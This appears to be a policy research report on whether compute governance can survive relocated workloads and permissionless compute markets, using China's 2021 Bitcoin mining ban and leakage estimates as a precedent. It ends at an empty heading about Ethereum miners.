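# Can Compute Governance Survive Relocated Workloads and Permissionless Compute Markets?

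## What compute governance controls, and three ways work could escape it

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means the processing power used to train or run a model, along with the chips and data centers that supply it. Some governments restrict which countries may buy the best chips. Some put legal duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Researchers have proposed going further, with registers of chips, identity checks on the people who rent them, and international limits on training. Almost all of these measures depend on an authority being able to find the hardware, or at least the company that controls it.

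### Why leading models need so many chips

A large language model is, at bottom, a very long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training runs text through the model, compares its prediction of each next word fragment (a token) with the real one, and shifts the parameters slightly toward a better guess. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six operations for every parameter and every token:

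C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

No single chip can do that in a useful time. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts its peak speed at 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second across 200,000 Nvidia chips, or about 10^15 per chip. At that speed, one chip would need about 1,200 years to train Llama 3.1. All 200,000 would need a little over two days, and longer in practice, since real runs reach only part of the peak speed. The chips also have to exchange results constantly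 as the parameters change, so developers usually put them at one site and connect them with links thousands of times faster than a home internet connection.

Developers keep buying more compute because it has reliably produced better models. The compute used for notable models doubled about every six months over the 13 years to 2023, while the computation a dollar buys took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference with larger clusters. The hardware for Colossus cost about $7 billion, and the system drew 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Pilz and colleagues found that the cost and power needs of leading systems had been doubling every year.

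### Four properties that make compute governable

Later work on compute governance usually starts from the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Training a model also takes data, algorithms and skilled people, which are hard for governments to control. The paper argues that compute differs from these in four respects.

It is detectable. A large AI data center covers the area of several football fields, needs industrial cooling and a big grid connection, and goes through a long permitting process. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centers with more than 100 megawatts of capacity existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable: whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, and capacity that one customer is using is not available to another. Nobody can take back an algorithm in that way once someone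 has published it. Compute is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. And it comes from a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends in turn on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center GPUs when the paper appeared. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a general parallel processor, and most AI training runs on chips of this type.)

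Some of these properties are more reliable than others. On detectability, the paper acknowledges that finding a data center does not show what runs inside it, that most large ones do ordinary computing, and that a determined owner could build underground at extra cost. A footnote adds that training spread across many sites might undermine detection altogether. Quantifiability is also limited because, although chips are easy to count, regulators rely on developers to report the size of a training run. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) examined the arrangements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical means of checking a developer's figure.

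### The main levers

Export controls restrict the supply chain. In October 2022, the United States barred companies from selling Chinese organizations the chips most relevant to AI or advanced equipment for making them. It updated the rules a year later. Both versions focused on data center hardware and left gaming chips largely unrestricted.

Compute thresholds impose duties on developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as a systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as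 a systemic risk.

That threshold still stands. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole law, shows no change to the article that sets it. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the same figure as of 27 July 2026. The article lets the Commission change the threshold through secondary legislation. The duties have applied since August 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

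California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), sets a threshold ten times higher, covering developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires transparency and incident reporting, and bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). The law also remains in force. In November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues advised California on how to implement it in *Trust but Verify*, and noted that it had already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

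President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump rescinded the order, including these federal thresholds, in January 2025.

Rahman cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Both are above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The European threshold also has a gap that would exist even if no work moved, because it covers only training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the AI Act's threshold leaves out inference, the computation a model uses when it answers, and that a developer might reach the same capability with far less training by using more compute at that stage.

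Governments can also regulate compute through cloud providers, since most AI developers rent their chips. Three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate the rental market outside China. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks would require such companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, much as banks must identify account holders. Executive Order 14110 included a rule of this kind for foreign customers. Ansari notes that providers already record chip-hours for billing, so most of the data exist. However, a customer can split work across several providers, so that no provider sees all of it.

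The remaining means of control is to monitor large data centers through satellite images, grid data or the heat they give off. Power use can reveal a big cluster, but it is not enough by itself to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

### Cryptocurrency mining as a precedent

Governments have rarely banned a kind of computing outright. The closest precedent comes from cryptocurrency mining, which China outlawed in 2021.

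Bitcoin keeps its record of payments on thousands of computers with no bank in charge, and miners add to that record in batches called blocks. To add a block, a miner runs a summary of it, together with an arbitrary number, through a formula that turns any input into a random-looking output, and keeps changing the number until the output falls below a target. No known method is better than guessing. The winner collects new bitcoins and fees, and the software resets the target about every two weeks so that a block arrives roughly every ten minutes however many machines are guessing. Hashrate is the number of guesses per second, for one machine or for the whole network. A lone miner might wait years for a win, so most join a mining pool, which combines its members' guesses and splits the rewards according to the work each has done. Pool operators can see the internet addresses their members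 connect from, which gives evidence of miners' locations that the payment record does not contain. Bitcoin miners use ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), chips that compute this one formula very efficiently and are useless for anything else. Some other coins, including Ethereum until September 2022, were suited to mining on GPUs. After a mining ban, the owner of an ASIC can ship it, hide it or scrap it, while the owner of a GPU can also use it for rendering images or for AI.

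The comparison between mining and AI has limits. Each guess in mining is independent, so the machines need no fast links to one another and can run in a shed with cheap electricity and a modest internet connection. A training cluster does need those fast links, which makes it much harder to move. But an AI developer may not need to move any hardware, because remote access lets it use chips in another country over a network.

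### Three ways out

The most obvious escape is to move the work to another country, either by relocating machines or by renting ones already there. The chips remain as easy to see and count, but for a different government. How much moving helps depends on what the rule covers. A ban on running machines inside a country stops at its border. The AI Act also covers the sale of the model, so it still applies to a company that trains abroad and sells in France. A foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there.

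Another way is to rent from a market with no gatekeeper, which undermines excludability. A decentralized GPU marketplace matches customers with people renting out GPUs and does not own the machines itself. Some have a company behind them that can turn a customer away or answer a subpoena. In a permissionless market, the protocol (the shared software rules) lets anyone buy or sell without a central operator's approval, so it is unclear whom a regulator would order to refuse a customer.

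The last route is to split a training run across several sites, each too small to attract attention. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In distributed training, one central entity coordinates several physically distant pools of compute. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Decentralized training uses compute contributed by a community, with no central coordinator. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet on GPUs on different continents.

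The second definition describes a goal more than something already achieved, since Kryś and colleagues also say that no training protocol was fully decentralized when they wrote. Ownership is the difference that matters to a regulator in practice. Distributed training has a single owner, usually a large, well-known company, while decentralized training runs on machines that belong to many independent owners, who may not know each other.

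Either method could serve what Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring, in which a developer divides one run into smaller workloads and places them with different cloud providers so that no provider sees anything worth reporting. New training algorithms make this easier because they let the sites exchange data far less often. Splitting a run makes it less likely to be noticed, but does not change its legal position under the AI Act, which counts the cumulative compute that went into a model. It also does not reduce the number of chips the run needs, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant.

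A developer can combine these routes, but all of them are likely to have drawbacks, such as shipping, delay, slower training or less reliable machines. A rule fails outright if the work continues elsewhere at the same scale and for about the same money. It may still partly work if developers can escape it but the work happens later, costs more or produces a worse model. The usual measure is leakage, the share of a rule's effect that is lost because the activity moves or the equipment goes to another unregulated use. If a ban closes 100 units of capacity and 60 reopen abroad, leakage is 60 percent, and the ban has still removed 40 units.

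Whether 40 is a success depends on the rule's purpose. An export control that triples a rival's training costs has achieved much of its purpose, but the same increase is not enough for a rule meant to keep anyone from building a particular dangerous model if one developer is willing to pay it.

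## Where Bitcoin mining went after China banned it in 2021

Chinese miners were moving their machines around the country long before the government banned mining. Each year many left Xinjiang, a largely coal-powered region in the northwest, for the southwestern province of Sichuan, where the rainy season made hydropower cheap. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that during the wet season of 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 percent, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1 to 9.6 percent. Rauchs worked at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research group whose monthly map is the main record of where mining took place up to January 2022.

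China's share of the world's hashrate was also falling before the ban, from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021. Over the same period, the United States' share rose from 4.1 to 16.8 percent and Kazakhstan's from 1.4 to 8.2 percent. Part of this shift may come from a change in the sample. The Block pointed out in *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) that Cambridge began including Foundry, a pool with mainly American members, only in February 2021. But an earlier version of Cambridge's map, without Foundry, already showed China's share down to 65 percent. Some of the mining that the United States gained after the ban would probably have gone there anyway.

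### The orders of May and June 2021

China had restricted cryptocurrency trading since 2017, but not mining. On 21 May 2021 a committee of the State Council, the country's cabinet, announced that it would "crack down on bitcoin mining and trading behaviour". This was the first time the cabinet had targeted mining companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*, and it was concerned about both financial stability and carbon emissions.

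Provincial governments enforced the ban. Xinjiang, Sichuan, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia had about 90 percent of Chinese mining, and all four acted within a month. Inner Mongolia published eight measures against mining on 25 May, Xinjiang ordered mines at industrial plants to shut on 9 June, Yunnan's energy bureau threatened to cut off miners' power on 12 June, and Sichuan told electricity companies to stop supplying miners on 18 June (George, Han and Salvo, *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, 2026). Qinghai, which borders Xinjiang and Sichuan, ordered its mines to close in the same weeks (Caixin, *Qinghai Province Orders Closure of All Cryptocurrency Mines*, 2021).

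Yunnan's order was narrower than the rest. Fortune (2021) reported that a notice of a complete ban, which the crypto press had picked up, was apparently fake. The real instructions targeted mines that bypassed the state grid by buying electricity directly from power stations. These mines are much harder to find than those on a utility's own network, which the utility can easily locate and disconnect. Off-grid power later became one of the main ways to hide a mine.

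Sichuan's method is the best documented. The province's order listed 26 companies for the local branch of State Grid, the state-owned utility, to close by Sunday 20 June, according to Ye and Feng's *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining*. Electricity suppliers also had to check their other customers for miners, cut off any they found and report back by 25 June. Officials had once held up nine of the 26 mines as model enterprises for using surplus hydropower, according to Feng and Borak. Power to every crypto mine in the province stopped at midnight that Sunday, according to Chinese media cited in Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021). Within a day of the order, three of the five largest mining pools had already lost between 10 and 22 percent of their hashrate, according to The Block's *Chinese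 bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge on Sichuan shutdown* (2021).

Cutting off electricity was a good way to enforce the ban. Miners draw a heavy load day and night, so a utility can identify them from its meters and disconnect them without seizing any machines. But this left the owners with their machines, and the Bitcoin reward for a winning guess is the same in any country.

The network's total hashrate fell sharply but briefly. It reached a low of 57.47 exahashes per second (EH/s, or billion billion guesses per second) on 27 June 2021. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), it had climbed to 193.64 EH/s by 21 December, close to its level before the ban, and it set a record of 248.11 EH/s in February 2022. The June low exaggerates the fall, because analysts estimate hashrate from how quickly miners find blocks, which over a single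 day depends partly on luck. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) put the drop for June at 38 percent, with a 20 percent rebound over July and August.

The ban may have had a lasting effect even though hashrate fully recovered, because the network would have grown without the ban and the recovered total includes new machines as well as relocated ones. George and colleagues estimate that relocation cancelled about a third of the ban's effect on electricity use.

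### Reading the map

At the end of August 2021, the Cambridge map showed the United States with 35.4 percent of global hashrate, Kazakhstan with 18.1 percent, Russia with 11.2 percent and China with none. By January 2022, the United States had 37.8 percent and China was back in second place with 21.1 percent. Kazakhstan had fallen to 13.2 percent and Russia to 4.7 percent.

Kazakhstan's hashrate rose from about 22 to 24.79 EH/s between August and January, but its share fell by almost five percentage points because the global total grew faster. The United States added 28 EH/s over the same months, more than Kazakhstan's total. Most US mining was in a few states with cheap electricity, and Georgia had 31 percent of the US total.

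To locate miners, Cambridge relied on the IP addresses that mining pools can see. A few pools sorted their members' hashrate by country, and in some cases by province or state, and sent Cambridge only the totals, which Cambridge then scaled up to the whole network. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* sets out the assumptions behind this estimate, two of which matter here.

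The map relies on the participating pools being representative of all miners. These pools covered between 32 and 38 percent of global hashrate, and most of them had been based in China. If American miners tended to use other pools, the map understated the American share. The sample also changed, since ViaBTC, one of the original pools, supplied no data after November 2021.

The other assumption is that an IP address reveals where a machine is. A miner can hide a machine's location with a virtual private network (VPN) or another proxy, a server that relays traffic so that it appears to come from the server's own location. Few miners normally have a reason to use a distant proxy, because it slows the connection and a miner who announces a block late may lose the reward to a rival. Under a ban, staying hidden is worth a slightly lower income.

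Miners hiding their locations appear to have distorted China's reported hashrate for 2021. It was effectively zero in July and August, then jumped to 30.47 EH/s in September, or 22.29 percent of the world total. Cambridge doubted that miners could have found or built enough hidden sites in a month to explain the jump. It thought it more likely that many had kept running through the summer behind foreign proxies, then switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer.

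A rough check against the published figures supports this explanation. American miners had 42.74 EH/s in August, or 35.4 percent of the total, which puts the whole network at about 121 EH/s. The Chinese figures for September imply a network of about 137 EH/s. If China had really gone from nothing to 30 EH/s, the rest of the world must have lost 14 or 15 EH/s in a month when relocated machines were coming online there. It is more likely that at least that much Chinese mining was attributed to other countries in August. Ireland and Germany together had 9 percent of global hashrate on the August map, or about 11 EH/s, though Cambridge knew of no significant mining in either country.

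Even so, most of the shutdown was real, because proxies don't change the network's total hashrate, which fell 38 percent in June. That drop was somewhat smaller than China's 46 percent share in April. Some of the difference may come from miners who never switched off, and some from growth elsewhere.

Electricity records offer a way to study the ban without relying on IP addresses. George and colleagues found that consumption fell significantly after the ban in three of the four main mining provinces, compared with provinces with little mining. Sichuan had no measurable decrease, despite its midnight shutdown. The researchers suggest that miners there may have gone underground, using off-grid power from the province's many small dams, and note that Sichuan's government had at first been lenient.

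### Underground mining and the return to China

Beijing tightened the rules during the rest of 2021. According to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021), the planning agency, the central bank and nine other authorities issued a joint notice against mining. In November, a spokesperson for the planning agency called the industry "extremely harmful", which Fortune took as a sign that some miners were still in the country.

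Hidden mining in China was mostly small and scattered. Miners needed only a power source that officials did not watch closely or did not mind them using.

The Cambridge data end in January 2022. The most regular source for later years is Hashrate Index, a data service of the American company Luxor. Luxor runs a mining pool, writes software for mining machines and trades the machines, so it knows the industry well but also has a commercial interest in it. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) gave China 14.1 percent of global hashrate in the last quarter of 2025, or about 145 EH/s, behind the United States and Russia. That was more than the whole network had in August 2021. But newer machines make many more guesses with the same electricity, so the number of machines and the power they used had grown much less than the hashrate.

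Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* cited this figure in November 2025, along with evidence from other sources. The research firm CryptoQuant estimated China's share even higher, at 15 to 20 percent of global capacity. Canaan, the second-largest maker of mining machines, earned 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. Those sales were legal because China had banned mining but not the manufacture or sale of the machines.

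Miners told Reuters they were using power that Xinjiang could not send elsewhere. A source at a mining-machine maker said some local governments had built too many data centers and had spare electricity and computing capacity. Industry sources also repeatedly mentioned Xinjiang to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025), although no public data break down Chinese mining by region. So the ban had weakened most where local sellers had cheap power and few other buyers. A province that cuts off a miner loses revenue, while the benefit goes mainly to Beijing.

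The central government has since tried again to stop mining. Shutdowns in Xinjiang in December 2025 took about 13 percent of Chinese capacity offline, according to Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*. On 6 February 2026 eight authorities issued a new notice that keeps the ban and requires existing mines to close, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *China’s new regulatory framework on RWA tokenisation, stablecoins and other virtual currency*. Tiger Brokers' *Eight Chinese Authorities Issue Enhanced Virtual Currency Regulations* reports that the notice also bars manufacturers from providing sales services for mining machines inside China, which closes the gap that Canaan had used. Enforcement would then no longer depend only on electricity suppliers.

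So far the notice has had little visible effect. Chinese hashrate fell from about 125 EH/s in January 2026 to 120 in the second quarter and 115 in the third, a drop of 8 percent. Philpot links the decline to continued enforcement in Xinjiang. But American hashrate fell by 14 percent over the same period, from 400 to 345 EH/s, without a ban, and China's share of the world total rose slightly.

The table gives each country's share of global hashrate in percent. The 2021 and 2022 figures come from Cambridge and the 2026 figures from Hashrate Index, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

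| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8 | 35.4 | 37.8 | 36.7 |
| China | 46 | 0 (reported) | 21.1 | 12.2 |
| Russia | 6.8 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 17.2 |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2 | 18.1 | 13.2 | about 1.6 |
| Iran | 4.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 | about 0.2 |

The fall in American mining was part of a global decline. Global hashrate fell from an average of about 1,066 EH/s in the first quarter of 2026 to 940 in the third. Philpot attributes the decline mainly to the price of Bitcoin, which had dropped by about half from its peak of $126,000 in October 2025. At the lower price, many older machines earned less than their electricity cost, so their owners turned them off.

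AI added to the pressure by competing for the same sites and power. Listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, and some are selling their bitcoins to pay for GPUs. The slump had ended by late October, when average hashrate was close to 1,100 EH/s, about 13 percent above July, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026).

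### What the host countries did next

Kazakhstan was the first big host country to reconsider hosting miners. Its hashrate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021, followed by repeated power cuts and then a week-long internet shutdown during the unrest of January 2022. The government raised taxes on miners and began cracking down on unregistered ones.

Newly arrived miners were in a weak position. BitFuFu, backed by the Chinese machine maker Bitmain, had moved to Kazakhstan after the ban. At the end of 2021, after weeks of power rationing, it abandoned 80,000 machines there and planned to start again in the United States, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Cleaning Crypto's Emissions*. Building a new American site took six to nine months, and shipping containers were scarce. A miner can threaten to leave, but leaving is expensive, and until it does, the host country controls its power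 supply.

Kazakhstan kept using that control to ration electricity, pursue illegal operators and make miners sell coins through the Astana International Financial Centre, a special financial zone in the capital. Many miners eventually left. By the third quarter of 2026, the country's hashrate was down to about 15 EH/s and it had dropped out of the world's top ten for the first time in years. The government recently changed course with a decree that offers tax exemptions and provides for gas-powered mining.

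Iran and Russia also restricted mining after blaming it for overloading their grids. Iran banned it for a month at a time. Its reported hashrate fell from 3.75 EH/s in August 2021 to 0.23 EH/s in January 2022, although miners there had as much reason as Chinese miners to hide their location. Iran's hashrate later fell again, from about 9 to 2 EH/s, because the American and Israeli strikes of February 2026 damaged energy infrastructure and made the power supply unreliable.

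Russia's hashrate also fell after China's ban, from 13.56 EH/s in August 2021 to 8.74 EH/s in January 2022. Cambridge had expected Russia to attract Chinese miners and suggested that political risk had deterred them, since the Russian central bank was then pressing for a national ban. Russia eventually banned mining only in certain regions, and it is now the second-largest mining country, with about 162 EH/s. A regional ban can protect a weak local grid while mining continues elsewhere in the country, but it does little to reduce mining overall.

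Some newer host countries limited mining before it could overwhelm them. Ethiopia, which has cheap power from a huge new dam, stopped issuing mining permits in mid-2025 but honored those it had already granted. A state investment company is now seeking stakes in new mines there. Norway began opposing new mining facilities the same year.

Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, with its grid under severe strain, yet its hashrate rose that quarter from about 5 to 6 EH/s. According to a specialist whom Philpot cites, most Venezuelan mining is state-run and uses power that the national grid cannot deliver to anyone else. The crackdown falls on private miners who draw electricity from residential lines.

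## How much of the ban's effect was lost to relocation

By early 2022 the Bitcoin network had more computing power than before China's ban. The Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, saw the recovery as a sign that miners can easily leave a country whose rules they dislike. But measuring the ban's effect requires estimating what would have happened without it, so researchers need to compare places the ban affected with places it didn't.

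### Comparing places with and without miners

George and colleagues, three economists in Singapore, made this comparison with electricity records. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in places a policy didn't affect from the change over the same period in places it did. If electricity use falls by 2 percent in a mining province and rises by 3 percent elsewhere, the estimated effect is a fall of 5 percent. The method assumes that electricity use would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the policy. Nobody can observe that directly, but electricity use in the two groups did move together in the year before the ban.

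In China, the researchers compared Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Yunnan with the other 27 provinces, month by month from January 2018 to July 2023. In the United States, they compared Texas, Georgia, New York, Kentucky and California with the 43 other contiguous states. They adjusted for weather, seasons and each place's long-term trend. Controlling for COVID-19 lockdowns, local economic activity and China's energy-saving targets barely changed the Chinese result.

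Across the four Chinese mining provinces, electricity use fell by an average of 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a month per province, or about 5 percent. It fell by 2,867 GWh in Inner Mongolia, 1,738 in Yunnan and 444 in Xinjiang, but did not fall in Sichuan. Because there are only four provinces and they differ so much, the average is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 2,480 GWh to a rise of about 140. Use rose by about 416 GWh a month in each of the five American states, with businesses and industry accounting for all of the increase.

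Trade records support the idea that mining moved to America. After the ban, Chinese exports of mining equipment to the main mining countries rose by 30 percent relative to similar products. American imports of mining machines rose by $209 million a month, or 58 percent, but only $39 million of that came directly from China. Some of the rest may have been Chinese machines sent through other countries. The increase peaked several months after the ban, so George and colleagues attribute it more to new American demand than to a clearance of idle Chinese stock. "Relocation" here therefore includes mining growth in Texas that used different machines from those shut down in China.

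### The leakage calculation

To estimate leakage, George and colleagues put the Chinese provinces and American states into a single regression. They report that electricity use fell by 1,692 GWh a month in each of the four provinces and rose by 419 in each of the five states:

(419 × 5) / (1,692 × 4) = 2,095 / 6,768 = 31 percent

The same calculation for electricity generated from fossil fuels gives 37 percent. On these figures, about two-thirds of the ban's effect survived.

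However, the published calculation probably understates leakage. Leaving out the controls, the regression is:

electricity use = β1 × (mining place, after ban) + β2 × (China, after ban) + β3 × (Chinese mining place, after ban)

β1 is 419, the rise in an American mining state relative to other American states. β3 is −1,692. But a Chinese mining province is also a mining place, so both terms apply to it, and its change relative to other Chinese provinces is 419 − 1,692 = −1,273. The 1,692 measures the gap between the two countries' mining areas, which already includes the American increase. Using 1,273 instead raises leakage to 41 percent. The separate regressions for each country give a similar answer, which suggests that this reading is right.

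| Calculation | Monthly fall per Chinese province (GWh) | Monthly rise per US state (GWh) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1,692 | 419 | 31% |
| Same regression, both terms applied to China | 1,273 | 419 | 41% |
| Separate regressions | 1,170 | 416 | 44% |
| Separate regressions, California not counted as a mining state | 1,170 | 313 (four states) | 27% |

For fossil generation, the corrected figure is about 54 percent instead of 37.

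The result depends heavily on California. Cambridge's map shows a lot of mining there, but George and colleagues found no press reports of large mines and suspect that some of the hashrate came through proxy servers. The state's business and industrial electricity use rose by 1,120 GWh a month while its household use fell by 371 GWh. People returning to offices after the pandemic could also produce this pattern, although controlling for lockdowns barely changed the average for the five states. Georgia had almost a third of American mining on Cambridge's map, yet its electricity use rose by only 172 GWh.

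The Chinese figures also look large next to independent estimates of Bitcoin's electricity use. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, revised Cambridge's model and estimated that the whole network used 89 terawatt-hours (TWh, or thousand GWh) in 2021. A monthly fall of 1,692 GWh in each of four provinces comes to 81 TWh a year, nearly as much as that worldwide total. The lower figure of 1,170 GWh comes to 56 TWh a year, but China's 46 percent share of the network in April 2021 would have used only about 41 TWh. Mining of other coins might explain some of the difference, but the regression may also have picked up declines unrelated to mining. If the true fall was 41 TWh, the American increase of about 25 TWh would mean leakage of about 60 percent.

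### Why hashrate recovered when leakage was only partial

Hashrate can recover fully even if leakage is only about a third. Suppose the network has 100 units of capacity, 46 of them in China. The ban closes those 46, and 15 of them, about a third, reopen abroad. If miners elsewhere then install 31 new units that they would have bought anyway, the total returns to 100.

New machines did contribute a lot. In Neumueller's revised model, machines released in 2021 provided about 21 percent of hashrate at the end of that year. Mining also became more efficient. *A deep dive into Bitcoin's environmental impact* (Neumueller, 2022) reports that hashrate rose by 76 percent between January 2021 and September 2022 while estimated electricity use fell by 1 percent. The recovery in hashrate therefore overstates the recovery in electricity use, which the leakage figure measures.

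But better machines cannot explain the whole gap, because on these estimates electricity use had also returned to about its old level. For leakage to be well below 100 percent, mining would have had to grow considerably without the ban. The separate regressions imply a net saving of about 31 TWh a year. Added to Neumueller's estimate of 95.5 TWh for 2022, this means that miners would have used a third more electricity without the ban. That might be realistic for late 2021, when mining was very profitable, but it is harder to believe for 2022, when low profits made much of the older hardware uneconomic to run.

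The ban led to some of the growth outside China. When Chinese miners switched off, every remaining machine earned a larger share of Bitcoin's fixed payout, which gave miners elsewhere a reason to buy equipment. They could not always use it immediately, because a shortage of sites after the ban left even the latest machines in warehouses.

Mining that stayed in China, about a fifth of the network in January 2022, also contributed to the recovery. Hidden miners who stayed on the public grid do not distort the leakage estimate much, because their electricity still appears in the provincial totals. Miners who switched to private dams, or moved to provinces in the comparison group, make the fall in China look bigger than it was and leakage look smaller.

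The calculation also covers only the five American states, which had about 75 percent of American mining. The rest was in the comparison group, which hides some of the American increase. Other countries are left out, although *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks loaded with processors crossing from China into Kazakhstan. George and colleagues looked for effects in other mining countries and found no clear increase in hashrate or electricity use, but their consumption data did not cover Kazakhstan, Russia or Iran. By one of their estimates, the value of Chinese equipment exports to mining countries other than the United States nearly doubled.

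Between April 2021 and January 2022, Kazakhstan's share of global hashrate rose by 5 percentage points and the American share by 21. If electricity use rose in the same proportion, including Kazakhstan would raise the US-only leakage estimate by roughly a quarter, or around ten percentage points.

Most of these corrections raise the estimate. Unless California's increase had little to do with mining, leakage of 40 to 60 percent seems more likely than 31 percent. Even at 60 percent, the ban would have had a substantial effect over two years.

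### One country acting alone

Some studies of carbon emissions suggest that the ban failed completely. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) summarizes a simulation by Sang and colleagues, which predicted that a Chinese ban would cut mining's worldwide emissions by 0.2 percent if miners spread out in proportion to existing mining, but raise them by 4.4 percent if miners went wherever was most profitable after shipping costs. The simulation assumed that all the hashrate would move, so it could not test how much actually did. *Bitcoin mining crackdown led to a 17% rise in carbon emissions* (Tully, 2022) reported a larger increase, which researchers attributed to miners replacing Chinese hydropower with Kazakh coal and American gas.

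George and colleagues found a net fall in fossil generation because they measured power station output after the miners left. In Yunnan, which gets over 80 percent of its electricity from renewables, fossil generation fell by about 900 GWh a month. When a mine running on hydropower closes, its electricity can go to other customers and replace coal power. Large new dams opened in Sichuan and Yunnan in the same months, but the overall result held when the researchers controlled for hydropower capacity.

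Electricity use is an imperfect measure for compute governance. A mine that moves from Inner Mongolia to Texas counts fully as leakage, even though American authorities can easily find it. A Sichuan mine that switches from the grid to a private dam may drop out of the statistics and count as a success, even though officials have lost track of it. The data also don't show who owned the machines or whether the new host would have cooperated with China.

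The estimates also cover a ban by only one country, while the United States and others remained open to miners. If the United States had joined the ban, miners would have lost their main destination, and leakage might have been much lower. Or miners might have moved to countries with worse power supplies and fewer records. It is impossible to tell from one country's ban which would have happened.

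A carbon price is a milder rule than a ban, but it creates a similar incentive to leave. *Does Carbon Pricing Displace Crypto-Mining Emissions?* (2026) asks whether the European Union's carbon price has pushed mining into Russia. Its model of a miner's profit in location *j* is:

profit = R(P, H) − e × (p + τ × κ)

R is revenue, which rises with the Bitcoin price P and falls as the network's hashrate H grows. The miner uses e units of electricity at a local price p. The last term is the local carbon price τ multiplied by κ, the emissions of whichever power station meets the extra demand. Revenue is the same everywhere, so a higher carbon price in Europe makes Russia relatively more attractive.

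The study tests this with daily data from 2019 to 2026. In Russia, power-sector emissions rose more strongly with the Bitcoin price when European carbon prices were also rising. This link was clearest at the low end of the range of daily emissions growth and appeared only after March 2020. The study found no reliable link in the EU or the rest of the world.

This is weak evidence of relocation. The study has no data on mining itself, and its main models explain very little of the daily variation in emissions. The estimated effect is also tiny. With the study's largest reliable coefficient for Russia, 0.066, a 5 percent rise in Bitcoin and a 3 percent rise in the carbon price on the same day would add about 0.01 percent to Russian power emissions. Mining accounts for only about 1.5 percent of the country's energy consumption, according to Russian energy ministry figures in www1.ru's *Russia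 Ranks Second in Global Mining, But Positions Are Weakening* (2026).

A daily link also can't show that mines relocated, because moving a mine from Germany to Siberia takes longer than a day. At most, it could show existing Russian miners turning machines on and off. The researchers also filled in missing market prices on about 31 percent of days. They say their result depends on two checks they had not yet run. One drops the filled-in days, and the other looks for the same pattern in household emissions, which mining should not affect.

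### What Ethereum's miners did with their GPUs

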